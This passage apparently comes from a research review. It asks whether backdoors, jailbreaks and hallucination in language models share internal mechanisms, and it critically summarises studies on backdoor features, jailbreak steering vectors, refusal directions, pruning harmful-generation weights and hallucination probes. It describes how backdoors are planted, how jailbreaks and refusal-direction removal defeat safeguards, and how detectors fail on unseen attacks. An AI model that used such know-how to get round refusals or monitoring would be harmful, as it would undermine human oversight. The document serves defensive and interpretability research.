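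Mahmoud and colleagues also removed the shared features' directions from the activations while training the model on poisoned examples, to see whether the backdoors would still form. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for the harmful-request backdoor and from 100% to 9% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The team compared general knowledge test scores only in the other models, where they stayed about the same. The method did not always work. For example, in Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

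### Detecting backdoors the classifier has not seen

In each of six models, Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-request backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

These averages slightly overstate the method's performance. The Qwen3-8B average of 0.784 includes the backdoor that the classifier was trained on (0.896) and leaves out the one made by editing weights (0.523). Over the six backdoors new to the classifier, the average is 0.72. On Llama-3.1-8B, results for new backdoors ranged from 0.98 for one that makes the model underperform to 0.29 for the refusal backdoor. An alarm based on the classifier would have done worse than chance against the refusal backdoor.

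The team made each clean prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one. This keeps the topic the same, but every triggered prompt also contains extra words. Some of the transfer could therefore come from the presence of any inserted text.

None of the five shared features reliably controlled an inductive backdoor, a type in which the model generalises from an association in its training data instead of memorising a trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli content and dates in other years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Two other features reliably controlled this behaviour, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

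*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also suggests that mechanisms are specific to each behaviour. The study examined models of three sizes in which a trigger switches the output language. The researchers copied activations from one run into another to find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, and these overlapped substantially with the heads that normally control the output language. If backdoors use the components that already produce the target behaviour, two backdoors will share components when their target behaviours rely on the same ones.

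*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of different triggers for the same behaviour. All its backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, but the triggers vary: some are inserted strings, some are literary styles (biblical or Shakespearean) and some are particular sentence structures. For each trigger, the team averaged the change in activation between a plain request and its triggered version. In the middle and later layers, these average changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

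Those figures are high, but much of the similarity could come from the shared behaviour. Suppose a plain harmful request puts the model in a state *r* in which it is about to refuse. Two triggers remove *r* and add unrelated vectors *t*₁ and *t*₂, so the changes are *t*₁ − *r* and *t*₂ − *r*. If *r* has length 1, each *t* has length 0.6 and all three vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the changes is 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74, even though the triggers have only the loss of refusal in common. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may contribute to these figures.

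They also planted a backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This substantially weakened the unknown backdoor too. The result is useful in practice, and it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. But the removal step trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain a strange word, and that training could generalize to other triggers even if the backdoors share no mechanism.

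### One vector against many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) provide the main evidence for a common jailbreak mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and chose the types that worked well on each of four chat models. For each type, they built a vector by averaging the difference in activation between the jailbreak and plain versions of the requests.

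They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model answered jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded, 20 of each type, so the success rate before steering was 100%. The table shows the success rate after steering with several of the vectors, averaged over all the jailbreak types tested on that model.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
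| Optimised suffix | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Poems | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Distracting tasks | 2% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Wikipedia article | 13% | 10% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Random vector of equal length | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

A vector derived from jailbreaks with unreadable suffixes also blocked jailbreaks written as poems and role-play. Random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks, sometimes by making the answer incoherent. But the jailbreak vectors stopped far more, and most of them led the model to refuse directly.

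This is good evidence of common control, but the vectors may control refusal rather than jailbreaking. The plain requests mostly led to refusals, so each vector contains the change from refusing to complying. Subtracting a vector pushes the model back towards refusing, and a model that refuses more will resist every type of jailbreak, however each one works.

The similarity between the vectors adds little evidence that the jailbreak types share a signature. Their cosines were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and subtracting the same plain requests from every type could produce values of that size even if the jailbreaks had nothing else in common.

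Ball and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks reduced activation along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. If this were the main mechanism, we would expect larger reductions to go with higher success rates, but there was no clear relationship between the two. In the 2026 version of the paper, the team says only that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

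### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, question whether all jailbreaks work through the same mechanism. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and labelled each as a success or a failure. Both groups therefore contain harmful requests in jailbreak wording.

When the training and test data included the same attacks, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether an attack would succeed with more than 80% accuracy in three models and at least 70% in two others. Guessing would give 50%. The team then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Accuracy on the missing attack averaged less than 70% in most cases and often fell below 50%. Transfer was consistently better only in a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

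Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features, but two details make this less certain. They report accuracy, which depends on the probe's threshold. A probe could rank the prompts from a new attack correctly and still score 50% if all its readings had shifted to one side of the threshold. Successful examples were also scarce in some models. The most successful attack on Llama-3.2-3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 out of 300, and the other nine succeeded on fewer.

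Pooling attacks avoids the scarcity but makes it harder to tell whether they share a signature. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in several models, and blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts in one model by skipping the layers where the separation was clearest. The paper cautions that separation in a layer is not evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. A classifier trained on a mixture of attacks could also learn a different cue for each attack.

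Kirch's transfer results and Ball's steering results are compatible because they concern different stages of an attack. An attack may succeed by using a fictional frame, a foreign language or a strange suffix, and the activations that predict its success may differ accordingly. But every successful attack has to end with the model not refusing. So a probe trained on one kind of attack can miss another, even though an intervention at the final stage blocks them all.

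### Several directions for refusal

Studies of refusal support this picture. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model extra safety training on jailbreaks and split the change this caused in its activations into perpendicular directions. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Several smaller ones responded to particular cues, such as words like "imagine" and "fictional", or a demand to begin the answer with a cheerful offer of help.

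In a worked example, the direction for fictional framing reduced the activation of the main refusal direction in a later layer, while the direction for cheerful openings increased it. Removing the direction for cheerful openings mostly affected the model's ability to recognise a single type of attack. So even training a model to refuse jailbreaks seems to teach it several cues that feed into one decision.

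The decision to refuse may also depend on several separate directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for refusal directions that barely affect one another when researchers remove them. The search found several, and removing any one of them made attacks succeed more often than removing a random direction did. Each additional direction had a weaker effect, either because the model has only a few such directions or because the search becomes harder as constraints accumulate.

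*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares directions from 11 groups of prompts. Some prompts ask for help with something harmful, while others are incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as though it were human. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Most of the directions were computed against the same pool of harmless prompts, so these figures, like Ball's, may overstate what the groups share.

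Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion. When the direction for safety refusals was removed, the model rarely refused harmful requests, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the groups unrelated to safety. Many directions are therefore enough to produce refusal, but judging by the removal test, refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

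This difference weakens any argument for unity that relies only on adding directions, because several separate directions can each produce the same behavior when added. To find out whether the behavior depends on a single direction, researchers have to remove that direction and see whether the behavior stops. Joad and colleagues found a core of sparse autoencoder features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features that affect only particular kinds, which suggests that refusal is partly unified.

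### The weights behind harmful answers

A successful jailbreak also requires the model to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that make this possible. They scored each weight *W* on a set of harmful answers:

importance = *W* × (rate at which the model's error on the answer changes with *W*)

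A strongly negative score means setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The team set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that were important for ordinary tasks.

This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer under a range of jailbreaks, including ones that disabled refusal or wrote the beginning of the answer for the model. Most other abilities survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

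Orgad and colleagues also selected weights using one type of harm, such as malware, after excluding prompts that overlapped with the type they planned to test. Removing those weights reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and other unrelated types of harmful content. By contrast, the weights for harmful answers had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

This is the best evidence that part of jailbreak compliance is unified, because it combines intervention with transfer. That part is the generation of harmful text, not the trick that gets past the safeguards. The pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain their dangers, and removing the weights for refusal left harmful generation intact. So compliance with a jailbreak involves at least two separable parts. A compact set of weights also does not imply a single direction in the activations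 that a detector could read before the model replies.

This unity also seems to depend on training. Orgad and colleagues followed the OLMo-3-7B models through successive stages of training. They could impair the models' ability to generate harmful content without relying on refusal, but only after the stage that trained the models to prefer some answers over others. They argue that safety training concentrates this ability in fewer weights. A model with little safety training might therefore have no compact mechanism for it.

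An earlier abstract of the study, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, made the broader claim that the compactness of the weights explains emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The later version drops "unified" from the title. In it, removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, but removing weights selected for that problem did.

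### Hallucination detectors on new data

Hallucination detectors have the weakest record of transferring to new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) began with RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions, summarise articles and turn structured data into prose. In all three tasks the prompt contains the source material, so a hallucination is a statement that the source does not support.

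One of the models, Llama-2-7B, hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-prose answers, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a classifier that labelled every data-to-prose answer a hallucination and every other answer correct. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the best published detector in their comparison and 0.70 and 0.71 for two others. A probe could identify the data-to-prose prompts perfectly from the activations, so the detectors could have achieved most of their performance by identifying the task.

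The team then took detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Five kinds of detector, from a linear probe to a classifier using sparse autoencoder features, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55.

This is a clear failure of transfer, but it is weaker evidence that hallucination has no common signal, because a detector that has learned to recognise data-to-prose prompts has nothing useful to transfer. The team's linear probes had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, but only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on. With probes this weak, the comparison was unlikely to reveal a shared signal even if one existed.

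Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, avoid that problem because their probes work well within each dataset. They used three models and three datasets that supply both a correct and a false answer for the model to read. A linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.952, while answer length alone never exceeded 0.61. The difference between the average activations for false and correct answers alone gave 0.834.

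Lee and colleagues also removed that difference from the activations, and detection fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that a single direction dominates, but the same would happen with any two groups. Once the groups' averages coincide, every linear score has the same average in both, so training a linear probe finds no useful direction. The 0.834 figure is more informative, and its gap from 0.952 shows that other directions help.

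The single direction does not hold across datasets. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12. The researchers suggest that different kinds of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggerating a source, have different geometries. Differences in dataset construction could also explain the low similarity.

A small follow-up at least partly supports the second explanation. Lee and colleagues took the direction from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers and applied it to answers that a Qwen model wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, and the directions for the two kinds of answer had a cosine of −0.095. Both kinds of answer came from the same benchmark, so a change of subject cannot explain the failure. The follow-up covered only one model and 817 answers, but CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in news summaries.

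They did find that the direction had some effect on behaviour. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, strengthening it made one model less truthful and removing it made the model more truthful, compared with ten random directions. They tested this on the same dataset they had used to find the direction, so the result doesn't show whether removing it would reduce hallucination on other datasets.

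Other studies suggest that hallucinations may fall into a few coherent groups. *HACK* (2025) focuses on false answers that models give despite having the relevant knowledge. When probes trained under one prompt setting were tested under others, their performance dropped by less than 5%. The settings differed in how they provoked the error, a smaller change than moving from trivia to summaries.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for truth and lies. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement transferred to the other four. But they did poorly on lies told to please the user and on statements made after an instruction to be dishonest, where a true statement is unexpected. A probe can therefore work on several types of factual statement and still fail when the reason for saying something false changes.

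Activations can contain a useful signal even when a detector transfers poorly between benchmarks. In tests designed to exclude artefacts of benchmark construction, *PARALLAX* found two kinds of internal probe that were consistently better than chance, with average AUROCs of about 0.88 on one benchmark across 12 models. One of the two, SAPLMA, was also one of the detectors that barely beat chance when Dubanowska and colleagues moved them from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

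### How the three compare

Jailbreaks appear the most unified, backdoors come second and hallucination is a distant third. This ranking rests mainly on intervention experiments. A vector from one type of jailbreak blocked nearly all the other types, and weights chosen for one type of harm also affected the other types. None of the five backdoor features worked that consistently, and for some backdoors all five failed. The intervention evidence for hallucination comes from within a single dataset.

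The two top-ranked kinds of failure would be much closer if they were ranked on detection alone. The average AUROC for unseen backdoors in Qwen3-8B is 0.72, which corresponds to about 66% accuracy at the best threshold if scores follow bell curves of equal width. Kirch and colleagues' probes usually averaged less than 70% accuracy on unseen jailbreaks. Neither result suggests a signature that an operator could rely on to detect new attacks.

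Jailbreaks are also more likely to look unified because, by definition, every successful one ends in the same behaviour, compliance with a harmful request. Backdoors can end in an insult, a refusal or a wrong label. Iwahana and colleagues' backdoors, which all had the same goal, looked much more alike than Mahmoud and colleagues' varied set. The fairest comparison would match the range of outcomes, and backdoors might then look as unified as jailbreaks.

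Of the three failures, hallucination is the hardest to explain by a common factor. A direction taken from one hallucination dataset may reflect that dataset more than hallucination itself, in which case its angle to a jailbreak or backdoor direction would mean little. Researchers would first need to show that directions from several hallucination datasets, including answers the model wrote itself, agree with one another.

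## Whether hallucination overlaps with jailbreaks and backdoors

Hallucination datasets agree poorly with one another, but researchers have still looked for links between hallucination and both jailbreaks and backdoors. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, and its results conflict. In some experiments, fixing either failure also reduced the other. In others, making a model more truthful made it more willing to help with harmful requests. There is much less evidence on hallucination and backdoors.

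### Jailbreaks and hallucination as optimisation problems

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, make the most direct case for overlap. They describe each failure as the result of minimising a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to some target. For a jailbreak, the target is a harmful answer *y*, and the attacker changes the prompt to minimise

jailbreak loss = −log *p*(*y*)

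where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives that answer.

For hallucination, they assume that the model attends to the wrong part of its input. Let *A*ᵢₜ be the share of attention that output token *i* pays to input position *t*. Jin and colleagues choose a position *t* and minimise the following, summed over the output tokens:

hallucination loss = −log *A*ᵢₜ + λ × (sum of log *A*ᵢⱼ over all other positions *j*)

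The first term falls as attention to the chosen position rises. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as attention to the other positions drops.

They then state two propositions:

- *Similar loss convergence*: the two losses approach the same value as the model's attention concentrates on the chosen position, its output concentrates on the chosen answer, and λ approaches 0.
- *Gradient consistency*: when λ is large, the two losses have similar gradients (the changes to the input that alter each loss fastest), because both gradients contain the same component.

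The propositions cannot apply at the same time, since λ must be close to 0 for one and far above 1 for the other.

The hallucination and jailbreak losses converge in the limit, but so would almost any two losses. With λ at 0, a token that puts 99% of its attention on the chosen position has a hallucination loss of −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The jailbreak loss is also about 0.01 if the harmful answer has a probability of 99%. A loss for making the model write a lasagne recipe would be the same if the recipe had that probability. The proof does not establish a more specific connection, because it sets the two losses equal and then solves for the attention weights that satisfy the equation.

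The common component in the gradients describes how a change to the input shifts the model's attention. Any loss that depends on attention, including the one for the recipe, has a similar component. Each loss gives the shifts its own weights, and these weights determine the gradient's direction. Suppose there are only two possible shifts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A loss that weights them 1 and 1 has the gradient (1, 1), and one that weights them 1 and −1 has the gradient (1, −1). These gradients are at right angles, although both combine the same two shifts.

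Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on 50 commonsense questions in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two vision-language models (models that take images as well as text), with the images switched off. Both losses fell over 80 steps of optimisation, which is expected because the optimisation minimises them. The similarity of the gradients is more surprising, with cosines above 0.93 for every λ from 0.1 to 100. But the study has no comparison with a harmless target. If a harmless target's gradient were just as close to the jailbreak gradient, the similarity would not be specific to failures.

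The definition of hallucination is a more basic problem. Forcing attention to a fixed position does not necessarily produce a false answer, and this test measured the loss rather than whether the answers were false.

### Defences tested on the other failure

The stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment that included images again. Jin and colleagues tested two methods for reducing hallucination, OPERA and VCD, and two prompts that defend against jailbreaks, each on both hallucination and jailbreaks. OPERA discourages the model from relying too much on a few summary tokens, and VCD compares the model's predictions for an image with those for a distorted copy. The table gives the range of changes, in percentage points, across two models and two benchmarks or attacks.

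| Method | Designed for | Rise in correct answers | Fall in jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | Hallucination | 23–26 | 40–47 |
| VCD | Hallucination | 16–24 | 44–52 |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 13–15 | 37–46 |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 11–13 | 49–54 |

These are large effects in both directions. Both hallucination methods even beat Goal Prioritization at stopping jailbreaks in all four comparisons.

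A simpler possible explanation for the rise in correct answers is that the defence prompts tell the model to take more care. Goal Prioritization tells it to write out its "internal thoughts" before its final response, and AdaShield tells it to examine the image carefully and work through a list of steps. Either instruction could help a model answer a visual question, whatever its effect on safety. A prompt that gave the same instructions without mentioning harm would test this.

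Another possible explanation for the fall in jailbreak success is that both attacks deliver the harmful request partly through an image, so a method that changes how the model uses images could interfere with the delivery. The hallucination methods would also have to work on text-only jailbreaks to show that the failures have something deeper in common.

### Truthfulness at the expense of refusal

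Inspired by Jin's paper, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found the opposite side effect in text-only models, which they report in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. (The backdoor study by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues is a separate paper.) They applied two published methods for making Llama-3-8B more truthful. Both methods raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA but also made it answer more harmful requests.

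They then built a direction by fine-tuning the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, using an add-on small enough to act as a single direction. Pushing the activations against this direction should make the model more truthful. The last two columns show how often the model gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests.

| Strength of push | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench | StrongReject |
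|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At full steering strength, the model gained 12 points of accuracy and lost most of its ability to refuse. The experiment did not include random directions of equal strength for comparison, and some of the steered answers begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy to help". General disruption may therefore have caused part of the loss of refusal, but disruption alone would not have raised accuracy.

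The push may have made the model more willing to answer in general, rather than more truthful. In the paper's main example, the original model refuses a question about race and crime, while the model pushed toward truthfulness lists crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests the model made them up.

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues looked for attention heads that affect both behaviours. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log probability of a false answer and of a correct answer fell:

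influence = fall for the false answer − fall for the correct answer

If switching off a head lowers the false answer's score by 0.5 and the correct answer's by 0.1, the head's influence is 0.4, so it favours the false answer. The team measured each head's influence on refusal in the same way, replacing false answers with refusals and correct answers with harmful ones. They report a notable overlap between the heads that favour false answers and those that favour refusal. When they disabled the 20 heads that overlapped most, the model answered many more harmful requests.

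That overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads. If half of them favoured false answers and, independently, half favoured refusal, about 256 would do both by chance. The model had to choose between options A and B in both tests, so heads that help it pick a letter could matter in both. The team identified the refusal heads using 157 harmful requests on which the push toward truthfulness had already stopped the model from refusing, so the selection favours heads affected by that push.

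Disabling the 20 heads doesn't settle the question either. Disabling heads that favour refusal should weaken refusal, whether or not they also favour false answers. A useful comparison would be to disable 20 other heads that favour refusal just as strongly but don't affect false answers.

### Separating the two signals

The same team also tried to protect refusal while a model learns something else. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention layers and used it to decompose the outputs of the overlapping heads. They kept the features associated with refusal but not with hallucination, and used them to define a subspace (the set of all combinations of several directions). During fine-tuning, they removed from each update *g* the part that lay in this subspace:

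*g*′ = *g* − (projection of *g* onto the refusal subspace)

If the refusal subspace were just the direction (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model could still learn, but not by moving along the refusal direction.

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers on AdvBench after being fine-tuned on commonsense questions, with and without harmful examples mixed in.

| What the fine-tuning protected | Harmless data | Data with 10% harmful examples added |
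|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| Random features | 3.1% | 40.0% |
| Refusal features | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed between 80% and 83% in all six cases, so protecting refusal barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with random features shows that the choice of features mattered.

This result supports separation more than overlap. If refusal and hallucination depended on the same dimension, blocking updates along it should also have limited what the model could learn about correct answers. Instead, the two seem to use different features in some of the same heads. But the team did not report TruthfulQA accuracy after this fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method removes the trade-off that motivated it.

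### Why the side effects point in opposite directions

If one general failure dimension controlled both behaviours, reducing hallucination should also reduce jailbreaks. Jin's results fit this prediction. If Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues' results suggest a common dimension at all, it is one along which one failure falls as the other rises.

Different starting rates may explain part of the conflict. Before any treatment, jailbreaks succeeded 75% to 86% of the time on Jin's models, while Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of harmful requests. A treatment that merely made responses to harmful requests less predictable would therefore lower the first rate and raise the second. Consistent with this, Jin's four methods left success rates between 24% and 48%. However, the strongest treatment raised Llama's rate to 75% on AdvBench, which is more than unpredictability would easily explain.

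The two studies also corrected different errors by different means. In Jin's study, OPERA and VCD changed how the model chooses its words, and the benchmarks tested mistakes about images. The Llama experiments changed the activations and used TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying both kinds of treatment to one vision-language model, using harmful requests that succeed about half the time. If the side effects still had opposite signs, the treatments rather than the starting points would be responsible.

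### Faulty representation or faulty control

The anomaly score LCF detected most attacks but was near chance on hallucination, which is one reason to suspect that the failures differ inside the model. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, propose that hallucination comes from faulty representation, in which the model selects or combines facts wrongly. They attribute refusal failure, meaning compliance with a harmful request, to faulty control over what the model does with the content it represents.

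Their method borrows from brain mapping. They ran Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on a wide range of tasks and recorded its sparse autoencoder features. They grouped features that responded to similar text into 270 "parcels" and had another language model name each parcel from the examples that activated it most. For each type of failure, they averaged each parcel's activation over the answer's tokens, then subtracted the average for failed answers from the average for normal ones.

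Refusals activated a parcel named Legal-Moral Evaluation much more than harmful answers did (a difference of 105). Harmful answers more strongly activated parcels for illicit behaviour and concrete actions. For hallucination, the pattern depended on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, correct answers activated a fact-checking parcel more (a difference of 48), and false answers activated Country Identification more (−39). On NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions, correct answers activated Country Identification more (+40). A detector that treated this parcel as a warning sign based on TruthfulQA would therefore tend to flag correct answers on NQ-Open.

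Sun and colleagues used a language model to label parcels as related to belief or to behavioural control. Hallucination and social bias changed the belief parcels more, while refusal failure and sycophancy changed the control parcels more. When the team repeated the comparison with 45 broader capabilities instead of parcels, the difference was no longer statistically significant for refusal failure or sycophancy.

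The content of the answers alone could produce this division. Refusals often mention laws and ethics, while trivia answers consist of names and places, and parcels named after those subjects will respond to them whatever caused the failure. The division is also less clear on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues classify hallucination as a failure of representation, but they attribute the TruthfulQA errors to weak "evaluative control" over misleading associations.

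They also built a detector for each failure from these differences. The hallucination detector had an average AUROC of 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in the larger Gemma2-9B, compared with 0.992 and 0.990 for the refusal failure detector. The detectors work on the finished answer, and a refusal is easy to tell apart from a set of harmful instructions, while a true and a false answer may differ by one name. The gap therefore does not show that the failures have different mechanisms.

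Steering could provide a better test. Sun and colleagues strengthened up to three parcels and suppressed up to three others, which raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3% to 98.6%. A similar intervention for hallucination improved accuracy on factual questions. Testing the refusal intervention on factual questions and the hallucination intervention on harmful requests would show whether the parcels for one failure also affect the other.

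### Using hallucinations to find backdoors

In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) connect hallucination with backdoors. They study vision-language models that an attacker has trained to produce a particular word, such as "dog", whenever a trigger appears. They argue that this training also makes the model slightly more likely to use the word without the trigger. Normally, the image overrides this tendency. When the image is degraded, the model relies more on its expectations about language and may hallucinate the word.

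HalluProbe encourages such hallucinations by adding noise to an image and combining the model's raw scores for each possible next word:

new score = (1 + λ) × score with the noisy image − λ × score with the original image

Suppose λ is 1 and the original image shows a kite. "Kite" scores 5 with the original image and 2 with the noisy one, so its new score is 2 × 2 − 5 = −1. "Dog" scores 1 and 3, so its new score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and the model writes "dog".

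Guo and colleagues do this for 100 ordinary images. They keep the words that appear in this output but not in the output from VCD, which suppresses hallucination. The detection score is the most common word's share of the kept words minus the second most common word's share. If "dog" made up 30% of these words and "table" 8%, the score would be 0.22. In a clean model, the top two words might make up 6% and 5%, for a score of 0.01. The method identified backdoored models with more than 90% accuracy across six attacks and three models.

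The method shows a link between the two failures, but not a common signature. It works because hallucinations in a backdoored model differ from ordinary ones, which vary from image to image. It also examines the model's written output rather than its activations, and detects whether a model has a backdoor rather than whether a trigger has just activated it. A backdoor that makes a model refuse requests or give harmful advice may have no single target word for the method to find.

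### Tool errors during an attack

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, come closer to a transfer test. They trained probes to predict whether the next tool call would be wrong, using ordinary runs of three models acting as agents. They then applied the probes, unchanged, while the agents were under attack. This tests whether a detector of ordinary errors still works when someone is manipulating the model, although a wrong tool call is not quite a hallucination and none of the attacks was a backdoor.

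For comparison, they also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three models.

| Condition | Probe | Entropy of the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.62–0.70 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Prompt injection | 0.64–0.70 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.64–0.73 | 0.73–0.80 |
| System override | 0.43–0.62 | 0.71–0.78 |

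The probes worked about as well under prompt injection and tool poisoning as they did without an attack. However, the test counted every wrong tool call, including those the agent would have made anyway, so the similar performance may not reflect transfer. The probes may have kept detecting ordinary errors and missed the ones the attacks caused.

Under system override, all three probes did worse than without an attack, and the probe for Qwen2.5-14B fell to 0.431, slightly worse than guessing. Entropy, a simple measure of uncertainty, reached 0.758 for the same model and attack. But entropy had an advantage, because Bhandari and Lingthep calculated it from the tool call itself, whereas the probe used the activations just before the model wrote the call.

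### Shared components without a shared cause

Two behaviours can depend on the same part of a model without having a common cause. Suppose one attention head outputs two numbers that vary independently from prompt to prompt. The first makes the model refuse, and the second makes it favour true answers. Switching off the head damages both behaviours, but a probe that reads the first number gives no information about the second, and steering one leaves the other unchanged. Thomson's overlapping elements are similar.

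Behaviours can also look alike because they lead to the same decision. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for refusal. They used five categories of request that models often refuse, including harmful, deceptive and sexual ones. They presented each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, then recorded the difference in activations. For each category, the two directions in which these differences varied most defined a plane. They did not study hallucination or backdoors, but their method would suit both.

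To compare two planes, they used the angles θ₁ and θ₂ between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

The overlap is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random planes in a model whose activations each contain 4,096 numbers have an overlap of about 2/4,096, or 0.0005.

The categories overlapped heavily at first. After Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions that best tracked whether the model would refuse or comply, the overlaps varied much more, and averaged 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B. These averages are still far above chance, but much of the original similarity came from the shared decision to refuse or comply. A comparison of hallucination with jailbreaks could overstate the similarity in the same way if both tests end in a choice between A and B, as they did in the search for overlapping attention heads.

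The remaining overlap did not reliably predict side effects. In Llama-3-8B, removing one category's plane from the activations changed the tendency to refuse requests in other categories by 91% as much, on average, as in the category itself. In Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 94%, although its categories overlapped less than half as much. Removing random planes had less than a hundredth of the effect.

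The side effects were also uneven between categories. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the harmful or sexual plane had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests. Correlations and cosines cannot reveal this asymmetry because they are the same in both directions. However, the planes that Sharma and colleagues removed still contained the refuse-or-comply signal, which may account for most of the side effects. Taking that signal out of each plane and removing only the remainder would show whether the categories affect one another in any other way.

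## Persona directions as a possible common cause

A cause common to all three failures would have to act before the processing that determines whether the model refuses or which fact it gives. The main candidate is the model's representation of its persona, the sort of character it is playing. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, such as doctors, liars and comedians, and it can predict that text better if it tracks who is speaking. If a jailbreak, a trigger and a question that produces a false answer all moved the model towards a careless or malicious speaker, a single direction in its activations could help cause all three failures.

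### Emergent misalignment

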